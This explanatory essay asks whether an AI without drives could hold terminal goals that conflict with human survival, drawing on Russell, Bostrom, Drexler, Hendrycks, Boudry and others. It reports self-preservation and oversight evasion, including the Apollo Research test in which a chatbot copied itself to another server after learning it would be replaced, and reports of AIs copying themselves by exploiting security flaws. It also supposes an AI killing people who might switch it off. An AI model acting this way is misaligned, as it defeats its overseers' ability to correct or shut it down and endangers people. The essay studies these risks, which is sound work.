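# Can an AI system without drives of its own have terminal goals that conflict with human survival?

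## What the question asks: goals, drives and human-made systems

Computer scientists and philosophers have long disputed whether AI systems could come to threaten human survival, and much of the dispute is about motives. Evolution gave animals hunger, fear and rivalry, whereas people build AI systems, train them largely on text that people wrote, and tell them what to do. Many researchers conclude that nothing in such a system could set it against its makers. Others reply that a system can do great harm without animal motives if it has a goal and enough skill at pursuing it. The two sides often use "want" and "goal" differently, so it helps to define these words before looking at the arguments.

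### Goals and drives

A *goal* is a result that a system steers towards, choosing actions because they lead there and choosing different ones when something gets in the way. For example, someone walking to the station takes a side street when the main road is shut, and a chess program changes its plan after an unexpected move. This definition doesn't require feelings or consciousness, and it covers even very simple systems. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) applies the AI term "agent", meaning anything that perceives and acts, to people, robots, corporations and even thermostats.

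A *terminal goal* is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one that it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Suppose a father saves for his daughter's schooling because he cares about her welfare for its own sake. His saving is instrumental and her welfare is terminal, so if schooling became free, he would stop saving but still care about her. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only terminal goal, which he calls "final", is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Getting better cameras to help it count would be an instrumental goal.

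A *drive* is a standing motive tied to a system's own upkeep. Human hunger, for example, returns every few hours whatever else the person is doing, and nobody assigned it. A drive is *intrinsic* if it is part of how the system is organised. A laptop that goes to sleep at five per cent battery does not qualify, because an engineer set that as a task. A machine with an intrinsic drive has to be imagined, as the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo does in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). His robot loses its skills unless it uses them, but using them makes it overheat, so everything it does affects whether it can carry on.

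The word "drive" has a second use that causes confusion. Stephen Omohundro, an early writer on the subject, used the term "basic AI drives" for tendencies that advanced systems will show unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom objects that the term suggests a felt urge, like a craving. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, but nobody calls that a drive. By the definitions above, Omohundro's drives are instrumental goals.

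An *inherited goal* is one that a system gets from its makers or users, through code, instructions, data or training. For example, a car's navigation system plots a route to the address the driver typed in. The nearest human case is upbringing, as when a woman runs the family bakery because her parents raised her to. "Inherited" describes where a goal came from, while "terminal" and "instrumental" describe its current role. The baker may bake only to please her parents, or she may have come to love baking for its own sake. People disagree about whether an AI system can make a goal its own in that way.

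In a London lecture in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told a story that shows how easily these notions are confused. In the story, researchers told a chatbot that they were about to replace it, then found that it had copied itself to another server. Hinton said such systems "want to survive like we do", which attributes a drive to them. Quanta Magazine traced the story to a test by Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models. In the transcripts, the researchers had ordered the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs, and had planted an email that announced the shutdown and explained how the chatbot might copy itself. When the magazine asked about a survival instinct, Hinton instead said that an intelligent agent will work out that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. On this account, survival is an instrumental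 goal that serves an inherited one, and the agent needs no drive to pursue it.

### How present systems come by their goals

Most of the systems now under discussion are large language models, and people shape their behavior at several stages. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes *pretraining*, in which a neural network learns to predict missing or subsequent words in billions of texts. Training strengthens the connections that produce good predictions and weakens those that produce bad ones. The network acquires a great deal of knowledge this way and learns to imitate people with all sorts of aims.

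*Reinforcement learning* follows the initial training on data and is part of the refinement stage that developers call post-training. The model produces answers or attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Capability improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning rewards a system for what it does but leaves largely unknown why the system does it, since many different goals can produce the same behaviour.

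A developer or user can also give a model an objective by writing instructions in ordinary language. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) describes language agents, in which a person supplies the objective, the model draws up a plan, and surrounding software carries out the plan and updates it as results come in. Such agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. An instruction normally affects the model only while it is in the text the model is working from, whereas the changes training made to the network persist from one job to the next.

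### The carbon dioxide example

One imaginary case will illustrate all the arguments. Russell (2019) asked in the New York Times what would happen if a superintelligent climate control system, tasked with returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial concentrations, came to believe that the solution was a human population of zero.

Suppose the operators of a very capable AI system tell it to bring carbon dioxide in the air down from today's level of more than 420 parts per million to 280, roughly the pre-industrial level. The system can plan, write software, order equipment and direct contractors. It feels no hunger or fear. It runs in data centres where people supply the power, repair the cooling and replace worn-out chips. The operators don't mention people in the instruction or specify which methods are acceptable.

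A system could lower carbon dioxide levels in many ways, such as replanting forests, replacing coal plants or building machines that filter the gas out of the air. Killing everyone who burns fuel could also lower them. The example does not depend on the system choosing that option.

### The two arguments in outline

The sceptical argument has four steps:

1. AI systems have no drives. They did not evolve, and nothing in them corresponds to hunger, fear or the urge to dominate.
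2. All their goals come from people.
3. People do not want human extinction, and the system needs people in order to run.
4. So such a system cannot have a terminal goal that conflicts with human survival.

Different writers supply different steps of the argument. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* argues that AI never went through natural selection, so it never needed a survival instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, likens AI development to the domestication of animals, with designers deciding which systems get to "reproduce" and favouring friendly and obedient ones. Heylighen gives the fullest recent version of steps 1 and 2, arguing that a language model has "acquired preferences" instead of inherent values and can at best form goals subordinate to a user's. In the general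 press, Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, attributes the fear of an AI uprising to a habit of crediting machines with emotions and drives they lack, but adds that a system which rewrote its own code to compete for resources could develop tendencies towards self-preservation.

The second half of step 3 comes from other sources. The research group AI Impacts observes that people run the power plants and that the specialised chips in data centres last about five to seven years. It adds that replacement chips come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, much of which depends on engineers' unwritten knowledge. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would probably doom itself. *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls the act "mass suicide" for AIs. Commenters there replied that this may be true today but may not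 be once machines can maintain themselves.

The opposing argument is about as short:

1. A system can pursue a goal skilfully with no drive behind it.
2. Where a goal came from does not limit what it is a goal for. People state their goals incompletely, and training can leave a system with goals that nobody chose.
3. For some goals, an effective way of reaching them would kill people, and the system's need for people may end or may not matter to the goal.
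4. So a system without drives can have a terminal goal that conflicts with human survival.

Step 2 relies on the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an agent with nearly any level of intelligence can have nearly any terminal goal. Step 3 often draws on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different terminal goals have reason to adopt some of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation.

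Russell agrees with the sceptics that an AI's objectives come from people, but he thinks the danger comes from those objectives, the ones "that we ourselves have inserted". His argument does not require a conscious machine that invents its own. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he answers Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who holds that AIs will lack self-preservation instincts unless people build them in. Russell replies that self-preservation will arise anyway, as a subgoal of whatever objective people do build in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) agrees that harmful behaviour can arise without anger, fear or ambition, but adds that a theoretical incentive does not show that a trained system will act on it. Showing that requires evidence about the particular system, its opportunities and its safeguards.

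The sceptical conclusion is that an AI system without drives of its own cannot have terminal goals that conflict with human survival. A single coherent counterexample would refute it and establish the opposing conclusion, that such a system is possible, but would leave open how likely one is. Many people on both sides care mostly about that likelihood, and treat claims about what is possible as if they were claims about what is likely.

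### Two kinds of conflict

"Conflict with human survival" also covers two situations. In *direct conflict*, a system has a terminal goal that is met only if people die out. A doomsday sect bent on ending the human race would have such a goal, as would an AI system successfully trained to pursue it. In *conflict through means*, the terminal goal is not about people, but the system pursues it in ways that would kill them, much as developers who drain a marsh to build houses kill frogs without any wish to harm them.

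If the carbon dioxide system took the route Russell describes, it would conflict with human survival through its means. Its goal does not require extinction, even if extinction would help, because the air can return to 280 parts per million with everyone alive. This would still be conflict through means if the deaths were a deliberate step, such as getting rid of people who might switch the system off, rather than a side effect. Tarsney draws a similar line between an AI whose final goal is itself catastrophic, like turning all the matter in the solar system into paperclips, and one that wipes people out to secure its power. The paperclip goal conflicts directly with human survival, even though it isn't about people, because "all the matter" includes their bodies and the planet they live on, whereas a goal of making a million paperclips could be met with everyone alive.

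Step 3 of the sceptical argument does not apply equally to the two cases. The fact that people do not want extinction is a good reason to expect that few of them would ask for it, but it is less clear what that fact implies about the side effects of other requests.

### Three questions that often run together

The dispute becomes easier to follow once it is split up:

- Can a system without drives have terminal goals at all?
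- Can those goals conflict with human survival?
- Can the system coherently pursue an outcome that would stop it running?

A person can answer yes to any one of these and no to another. Di Paolo's objection, for instance, concerns whether such systems have goals of their own. In the tradition Di Paolo works in, caring about anything starts from a body that has to keep itself going, so survival has to be the core goal and cannot be a subgoal that a machine derives from its orders. In the same Quanta Magazine essay, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that intelligent agents reason from having a goal to seeking unlimited power and protecting themselves, and observes that a person sent for coffee does not start gathering the world's resources. Mitchell's objection would hold even if machines had terminal goals.

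Specialists also disagree about what it means for an AI to have goals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgments of 272 experts, one participant commented that harm comes from human values imprinted on the model and not from any goals of the AI's own. Another counted any harmful action outside human intention as "pursuing a goal", however the goal came about. A third described an AI working through a checklist it had written to complete a job, such as moving a database to another language, and insisted that a subtask on the list is "still an AI goal". The subtask is a goal in the thin sense, but it is an instrumental one, and it remains an open question whether anything terminal lies behind it other than the wishes of the person who ordered the job.

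The sceptical argument is least consistent on the last question on the list. According to step 1, the system has no urge to keep running. In step 3, its need for people is supposed to hold it back, but that need can restrain the system only if continuing to run matters to it. Heylighen, who defends step 1, expects that an AI whose electricity failed would stop without trying to restore the supply, because the energy flow plays no part in its decisions. AI Impacts, which defends step 3, assumes that the system has long-term goals and therefore an instrumental reason to survive.

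The wording of the goal also matters here. If the operators ask the system to *lower* carbon dioxide to 280 parts per million, the air could reach that level with every data centre switched off, but if they ask it to *hold* carbon dioxide there, something has to keep regulating it.

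## What a drive is, and what follows if AI lacks one

An animal's body has to hold certain quantities steady, such as its temperature and blood sugar. Biologists call this *homeostasis*, and they call the level the body maintains a *set point*. Homeostasis gives "drive" an exact meaning, which makes it easier to see what present AI systems lack and how much that matters.

### Drive as distance from a set point

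In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Keramati and Gutkin define a drive as the distance between the state of an animal's body and its set point. A reward is the fall in that distance after the animal does something. Theories of reinforcement learning explain how an animal learns to get more reward, but not why food is rewarding. Under Keramati and Gutkin's definition, food is rewarding because it brings the body closer to its set point.

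For a single bodily quantity, and with the simplest settings of the model, the definitions come to this, where s is the set point and h is the present level:

drive = |s − h|

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose an animal's blood sugar has a set point of 100 units and now stands at 70, and each snack adds 20 units.

| Snack | Blood sugar before | Blood sugar after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
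|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Second | 90 | 110 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Third | 110 | 130 | 10 | 30 | −20 |

The snacks are identical, so the difference in reward comes entirely from the animal's condition. Most scoring rules for machines don't depend on the machine's condition. A chess program gets the same score for a win whether its computer is working well or about to fail.

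The full model covers many bodily quantities. It raises each gap to a power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root of the total. Keramati and Gutkin choose n larger than m, and m larger than 1, so that large gaps count disproportionately. With one quantity, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the gap. A 20-unit snack is then worth 800 to an animal that is 30 units short (its drive falls from 900 to 100) and 2,000 to one that is 60 units short (its drive falls from 3,600 to 1,600). This fits the observation that hungrier animals work harder for food.

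Keramati and Gutkin also proved that an animal that maximises this kind of reward will keep its body as stable as it can, provided it values early rewards above late ones. Suppose an animal is 30 units short of its set point and can eat enough to return to it either now or in two hours. The reward is 30 either way. If each hour of delay cuts the reward's value by a tenth, eating now is worth 30 and waiting is worth 24.3, so the animal eats now. Without this discount, it would have no reason to hurry, even if the delay put its life at risk.

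Drives can also shape behaviour before any need arises. In one experiment that the model reproduces, animals received a signal each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

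A system can have a standing target, and can learn to close the gap, without having a drive. The formula would also fit the carbon dioxide system, for example. With the air at 420 parts per million and a target of 280, the gap is 140, and a plan that brought the air down to 350 would get a reward of 70. But that quantity is in the atmosphere and has nothing to do with the system's own upkeep. A set point for the system's power supply or chip temperature would be closer to a drive. Even that would be an intrinsic drive only if it underlay everything the system learned, as blood sugar does for the animal, rather than being one more task.

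### Machines could have drives

These equations don't require a biological body, and some researchers want to implement them in machines. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, point out that people often define machine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. They propose that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as an overarching goal of its own, as organisms do. According to the review *Artificial consciousness*, they think such a machine could acquire a source of motivation and a way to judge its own behaviour, similar to feelings in animals.

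Engineers have already built simple versions of drives. *A biologically inspired decision-making system* describes work from the early 2000s in which Arkin and colleagues gave the robot dog Aibo artificial physiological needs and had it choose actions to satisfy them. Konidaris and Barto built a robot model that acts to keep such needs met. More recently, researchers have combined Keramati and Gutkin's type of reward with modern neural networks, as in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*.

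The claim that AI has no drives therefore describes the systems that people have mostly chosen to build, and it looks right for today's language models. Neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning normally scores a model on the state of its hardware or power supply. *The Embodied Hijack*, a paper from August 2026, observes that present systems neither maintain themselves nor operate to preserve their own existence. The philosopher Maarten Boudry points out in an essay for Human Progress that no chess engine resists being switched off just before it delivers mate.

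### The argument from evolution

Why should anyone expect future systems to be the same? The usual answer compares the process that made animals with the process that makes AI:

1. Natural selection kept the animals that survived and reproduced, and this gave them motives that serve survival.
2. Developers keep the AI designs that people find useful, and whether a system preserves itself is not part of the test.
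3. A selection process tends to produce the motives that it rewards.
4. So AI systems do not have survival motives by default.

In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal to fight but do not make it want to. They add that the link between intelligence and dominance is weak even among animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates.

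These comparisons support the view that intelligence alone does not produce a will to dominate. Zador and LeCun go further and conclude that even in the worst case robots "will remain under our command". That doesn't follow from their premise that intelligence serves whatever goals people set, since an intelligent system would pursue a badly chosen goal as skillfully as a good one.

*The Resource Frame* (Drexler, 2026) makes the case more carefully. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people see AI through a "creature frame". They expect any intelligent system to act as a single agent that pursues its own goals, preserves itself and resists limits, because every intelligent thing they have met evolved. He recommends a "resource frame", in which AI is a pool of capabilities that people can shape, combine and direct.

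Much of his argument is that selection acts on different things in nature and in AI development. In nature it acts on whole organisms, each at the end of an unbroken chain of DNA copying billions of years long. Any organism that didn't live long enough to copy its DNA dropped out of the chain, so self-preservation came before everything else. In AI development, selection acts on a network's numerical settings, its architecture, and its training methods and data, and developers keep whatever does better on the training tasks. A dead organism contributes nothing more to its species, but an unsuccessful intermediate version of a network helps the training procedure find a better direction. AI teams can also adopt each other's good ideas, whereas bats could not copy the wings of birds.

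Much of what an animal must do is therefore optional for an AI system. An animal has to stay alive, but a developer can start a model for one task, stop it, and run copies of it the next day. A single application may use dozens of models, each for only a moment. Drexler doubts that such an arrangement has any lasting "self" for a survival motive to protect.

He allows that self-preserving behaviour can arise in other ways, and his argument depends on a distinction he draws in a footnote between *foundational* and *contingent* agency. Organisms have foundational agency, in which survival organises everything else. Contingent agency comes from particular conditions and design choices, such as reinforcement learning in which a system acts on an environment, imitation of the goal-directed people in its training data, designs that maintain a goal over time, and companies' use of AI to maximise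 profit. He thinks developers and regulators can deal with contingent agency case by case, but that foundational drives would be much harder to counter.

Drexler claims that survival drives do not emerge by default from current methods, and that people can build highly capable AI that stays steerable. He also argues that the resource frame describes AI development better than the creature frame, and that the creature frame leads safety researchers to work on the wrong problems. He agrees that AI systems already act in goal-directed ways. He does not reject arguments from instrumental convergence, but says they apply only to systems that really pursue final goals. He does not claim that AI development is free of serious risk or that capable systems are automatically safe.

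Drexler adds that the burden of proof falls on his opponents, because they need to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he only needs to show that some designs do not. This is fair if the question is whether safe designs exist. But anyone who claims that a system without drives *cannot* have a terminal goal that conflicts with human survival has to rule out every counterexample, and Drexler's distinction between foundational and contingent agency leaves room for them.

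### Does competition amount to natural selection?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety more directly challenges the claim that developers select for usefulness. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI is still subject to natural selection. He relies on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Web browsers meet these conditions without DNA, as Internet Explorer died out while rival browsers came to imitate Chrome. AI systems meet them too, since companies customise different versions, build new models from old ones and copy whatever works.

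Hendrycks then argues that the winners will tend to be "selfish", meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own design at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's system has more options and will sometimes do better because of them, so other companies copy it. If this happens many times, with new generations of AI arriving far faster than generations of animals, the most widespread systems may be ones that nobody would have chosen at the start.

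Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich give the most detailed answer in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs. A dog that bites people is likely to be put down or kept from breeding. Selfishness is typical of *blind* selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses who reproduces. They accuse Hendrycks of starting from the broad definition of natural selection and drawing conclusions that hold only for the blind kind.

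Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. People decided which AI models to build, release and drop. GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they also describe natural selection as a matter of degree. They place AI far from the typical case because ideas pass between companies, designs change in large planned leaps, and people with some foresight do the choosing.

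In reply to the worry that competition could push those people into bad choices, Boudry and Friederich argue that it has often made dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete on their safety records, and security failures exposed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. They admit that AI can go wrong in far more ways than a reactor can, and that engineers understand neural networks much less well than aeroplanes. But they observe that breeders worked in similar ignorance for most of history, though potato varieties did sometimes turn poisonous.

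Boudry and Friederich have the stronger argument about where drives come from. Competition for customers rewards different traits than competition for survival in the wild. Hendrycks's example of the two companies is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on the AI having a drive. An AI that breaks the law whenever it can get away with it has a loose rule, and it can do damage without wanting to survive. Whether the market rewards loose rules depends on customers, courts and regulators, and past experience with airlines is only a rough guide.

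Boudry and Friederich also say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An AI that an army develops to be as lethal as possible is domesticated by their test, because people control its reproduction. They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision, enough rounds of this would probably produce survival motives like those of animals.

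### The "Evolvable AI" exchange

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that this state may be close. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, points to automated searches that evolve prompts and models, and to agents that reward and deploy themselves. They distinguish "breeder" settings, where people control reproduction, from open "ecosystem" settings, where nobody does, which is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

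The three authors think that the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Cattle breeders selected for milk, which doesn't affect how well people can control cows, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, and superior cognitive ability is what lets people control animals. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the team also warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for the traits that escape control, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

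Boudry answered at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which appeared as Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). On cognitive ability, he points out that chess computers have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is a weak test, since a chess engine can only choose moves on a board, while the worry is about systems that write code and operate other computers.

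Boudry is more persuasive about present methods. The paper on evolvable AI gives the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example of research that is slowly moving towards an ecosystem. This program takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry notes that people chose the coding tests, which largely determine which agents are used to produce new versions. He contrasts the program with Tierra, a confined digital world where parasites and arms races did evolve. In Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and no one sets the standard for which ones succeed.

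Müller and his colleagues also objected that control over AI is already spread among many people. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, and some people will select for skill at evading filters or carrying out attacks. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, and that dog breeds came from thousands of people with different tastes. He grants that bad actors can breed harmful systems, but attributes the harm to human intentions.

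Boudry then published a condensed version as a commentary in PNAS, titled "Domesticated, not feral". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, in one case by breaking into other computers through security flaws. They concede that this copying is not a product of evolution, but they worry that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible, and they want regulation before that happens.

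Boudry responded on his own site that dog breeders, too, always judged by outward traits and knew nothing of the underlying genetics. He objects to the appeal to the precautionary principle, which in his view ignores the benefits lost by forgoing a technology, but he supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. If such agents did get loose, he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In a footnote he makes an exception for our own ancestors, who drove several large animal species to extinction, but he thinks feral AIs would be in a weaker position because they would have to compete with obedient ones.

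Both sides accept that survival motives would come from selection for survival, and they mostly disagree about how near such selection is. An agreed measure would make the dispute easier to settle. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for one so that regulators can tell when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls on copying.

### From "no drives" to "no dangerous goals"

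The strongest version of the argument from evolution shows that AI systems will not have survival motives merely because they are intelligent, and that evolution is unlikely to supply them as long as people control which systems get copied. This undercuts a good deal of science fiction. Sceptics often also conclude that AI systems have no real goals or that their goals are harmless, but the argument does not show either.

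In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry separates two meanings of "goal". The goals of evolved creatures are fixed drives that operate in every context and come with a sense of self, whereas those of digital systems are narrow, short-sighted targets that apply in one context and involve no self. He thinks most predictions of AI takeover rely on the unstated assumption that these targets are drives.

The warning is useful, but the two meanings don't cover every case. Suppose the operators tell the carbon dioxide system to hold the air at 280 parts per million for the next century, give it a budget, and let it choose its own methods. Its target would be neither narrow nor short-sighted, yet the system would still have no self or drive. In the Human Progress essay, Boudry says that developers should always make an AI's goals conditional, so that it pursues them only while it is running and always subject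 to further instructions. That is good engineering advice, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone will follow it or that training will always produce what the developers intended.

He also remarks that a language model with no question to answer will sit there "until the end of time". That is true of an idle chatbot but not of an agent in the middle of a long job. A reader made a similar point in a comment on his essay, adding that such agents can handle increasingly long jobs.

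Harm doesn't require a drive either, and some of the best examples come from the sceptics. Boudry notes that a virus can cause havoc without wanting to kill anyone. Drexler worries mainly about systems that become very good at giving people what they appear to want. He cites social media algorithms, which promoted addiction and polarisation while doing exactly what their makers had selected them to do. Boudry and Friederich treat instrumental convergence as outside the scope of their paper, so their argument leaves open whether a system would protect itself as a means to some other goal.

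Freestone's *There is only one goal or drive* argues that self-perpetuation is the only thing in nature that deserves to be called a goal, and that people are safe from rogue AI as long as its tasks have no connection with its own survival. He makes an exception for a very powerful AI, which might commit itself entirely to a doomed course of action, destroy humanity along the way, and then shut down because nobody was left to run the power plants. The missing drive is part of the problem in this case, because an AI that doesn't seek to survive has no reason to spare people just because it needs them to keep running.

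## Whether only living things can have goals

An AI that destroyed humanity in pursuit of a task, and then stopped because nobody was left to run the power plants, would have had a goal without a drive to survive. Some biologists and philosophers would deny that it had a goal, because they think only a living thing, or a machine organised like one, can have goals of its own. Others think the right kind of learning is enough, and still others think a system has a goal if it reliably behaves as though it does.

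Four systems help to compare these views. A thermostat switches on the heating when a room gets cold. A bacterium swims towards sugar. A chess program picks moves that lead to checkmate. A language-model agent has a week to find and lease land for planting trees, as part of the carbon dioxide project. It searches land records, emails owners, keeps notes on its progress, and looks for another site when an owner pulls out.

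### Goals that come from staying alive

In 1790 Immanuel Kant compared a watch with a tree. The parts of a watch exist for one another's sake, as when one wheel moves the next, but no wheel makes another and a broken watch doesn't repair itself. A tree grows its own parts, repairs damage and produces seeds. Kant concluded that organisms have a power to form themselves that machines lack. He thought people have to think of organisms in terms of purpose, but that science couldn't show that purpose is in them.

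The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1966 that an organism has needs because it must keep taking in matter and energy to exist, and that these needs make some outcomes good for it and others bad. A machine can stand idle for a year without harm. Jonas used this contrast to argue against scientists who had claimed since the 1940s that a machine has a purpose if feedback guides it to a target.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela later made the idea more exact, coining the word *autopoiesis* to describe systems that continually produce themselves. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes how this works in a cell. Metabolism makes proteins and fats, which assemble into membranes and molecular pumps. The pumps control what enters and leaves, which maintains the conditions new proteins need to fold into working shapes. Each process depends on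 the others, and if they stop, the cell falls apart.

On this view, a bacterium's first goal is to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal. It swims towards sugar because sugar helps to keep it going, and it doesn't need a mind to do this. Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes and can even choose among tasks, but he thinks they always act for somebody else, who supplied the objective, the data and the computer. Machine learning makes this harder to see because the developers specify the objective indirectly. He adds that people can store a program, erase it and load it again without affecting its performance, so it has nothing to lose.

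Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain what pursuing a goal involves through the example of a party guest who wants ginger ale in a particular glass. The guest tries the fridge, the pantry and a shop, finds the drink in a café, and then looks for the glass. Every search is a means to some larger goal. When all the means to one goal fail, the guest has to return to the larger goal it served and find another way to meet that. The highest goal is to maintain the guest's whole organised way of acting, including habits and social ties.

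Barandiaran and Rama say that behaviour is truly purposeful only if the goal starts it and guides corrections when something disturbs or blocks it, and if what happens afterwards depends on whether the agent succeeded. A washing machine stuck on one cycle fails this test. So does a robot that halts after a failure and merely records it, because the failure makes no difference to the robot.

The tree-planting agent does surprisingly well by these standards. The instruction gets it started, it works around obstacles, and when one approach fails it tries another. It lacks the top of the structure, because its chain of means and ends stops at the operators' request. Barandiaran and Rama accept that such artefacts may be "goal-directed", but say that they head for end-states somebody else has defined and so have no purposes of their own. They therefore disagree with engineers mostly about what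 gives a goal its force, and only partly about what the machine can do.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the same tradition to language models. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a model isn't the product of its own activity, doesn't generate its own norms, and is at best partly the source of its interactions with the world. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to remember what he is trying to do. Agent software can similarly store a model's goals and plans as text and feed them back to it.

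Ezequiel Di Paolo reaches the same conclusion in the Quanta Magazine essay. If a language model were organised like a living thing, its output would have to maintain the network that produced it, and the wrong words would put the model at risk. In fact, according to the essay, "what it says has no bearing on what it is". That is true of a model in ordinary use but less so during reinforcement learning, when the model's answers determine how its network changes. Even then, the network would stay intact if the training stopped.

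The organismic account explains well why a bacterium has something at stake and a thermostat doesn't, but it explains people less well. If self-maintenance is the only terminal goal, then a father's concern for his daughter's welfare is a means to maintaining himself, which is not how most parents would describe it. Barandiaran and Rama can reply that being a parent is part of the self he maintains. But if the self is a web of habits and commitments and not just a body, it is less obvious that only something with a metabolism could have one, since Di Paolo's imagined example is a robot.

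### Goals that come from learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that an individual's history determines whether its behaviour counts as action. Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets, finds them tasty and learns to eat them. A state in its visual system occurs when it sees red pellets, and learning has connected that state to pecking *because* the state indicates red pellets. For Dretske, the bird now acts on a kind of belief. A thermostat also has an internal state that tracks the temperature and triggers the heating, but its manufacturer made the connection, so in his view the thermostat doesn't act.

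Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, thinks Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures of pandas using internal patterns that correlate with pandas. It meets the conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin attributes this to how it learned. In supervised learning, the system receives the correct answer after each attempt, and its answer has no effect on what it sees next. In reinforcement learning, it receives only a reward, and its action helps determine its next situation, so to do well it must learn to take actions that lead to reward later.

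Butlin illustrates this with *Q-learning*, a method that Google DeepMind used to train a network on Atari video games. The system keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward it can expect after each action in each situation. After acting, it corrects the estimate by an error:

error = R + γ × Q(next) − Q(now)

R is the immediate reward, Q(now) is the estimate for the action just taken, and Q(next) is the estimate for the best action available afterwards. The number γ makes later rewards count for less.

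Suppose that in a simple game, picking up a coin scores 1 point and ends the game. Opening a door scores nothing but leads to a treasure worth 10. All the estimates start at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the system corrects each estimate by the full error. The first time the system takes the treasure, its estimate for taking it rises to 10. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for that action rises to 9. The coin is worth only 1, so from then on the system opens the door, and it does so because of what opening the door leads to. This history involves no drive or body, and Butlin argues that such a history is what gives a system a goal.

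A bacterium probably has no goal under the definition Butlin gives for AI systems, because its attraction to sugar comes from evolution. He leaves living things for later work, but says it would count in the theory's favour if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms did not. On his definition, a chess program that searches ahead using rules and a scoring method supplied by programmers is only a planner, and one trained to copy grandmasters' moves is only a mimic, so neither has a goal. One that learned by playing games and being rewarded for wins does have a goal, and keeps it after training stops. Butlin (2023) adds in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that a reinforcement learner may even act for reasons if it uses a model of its surroundings to look ahead.

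Language models are the hardest case because developers use both supervised and reinforcement learning to train them. Butlin classes pretraining with supervised learning, because the model's guesses don't affect the text it sees next. He concludes that a model with only this training has no goals, even though each word it produces when in use becomes part of its next input. He was writing about GPT-3, and mentioned that OpenAI had refined a version of it, InstructGPT, with reinforcement learning from people's ratings.

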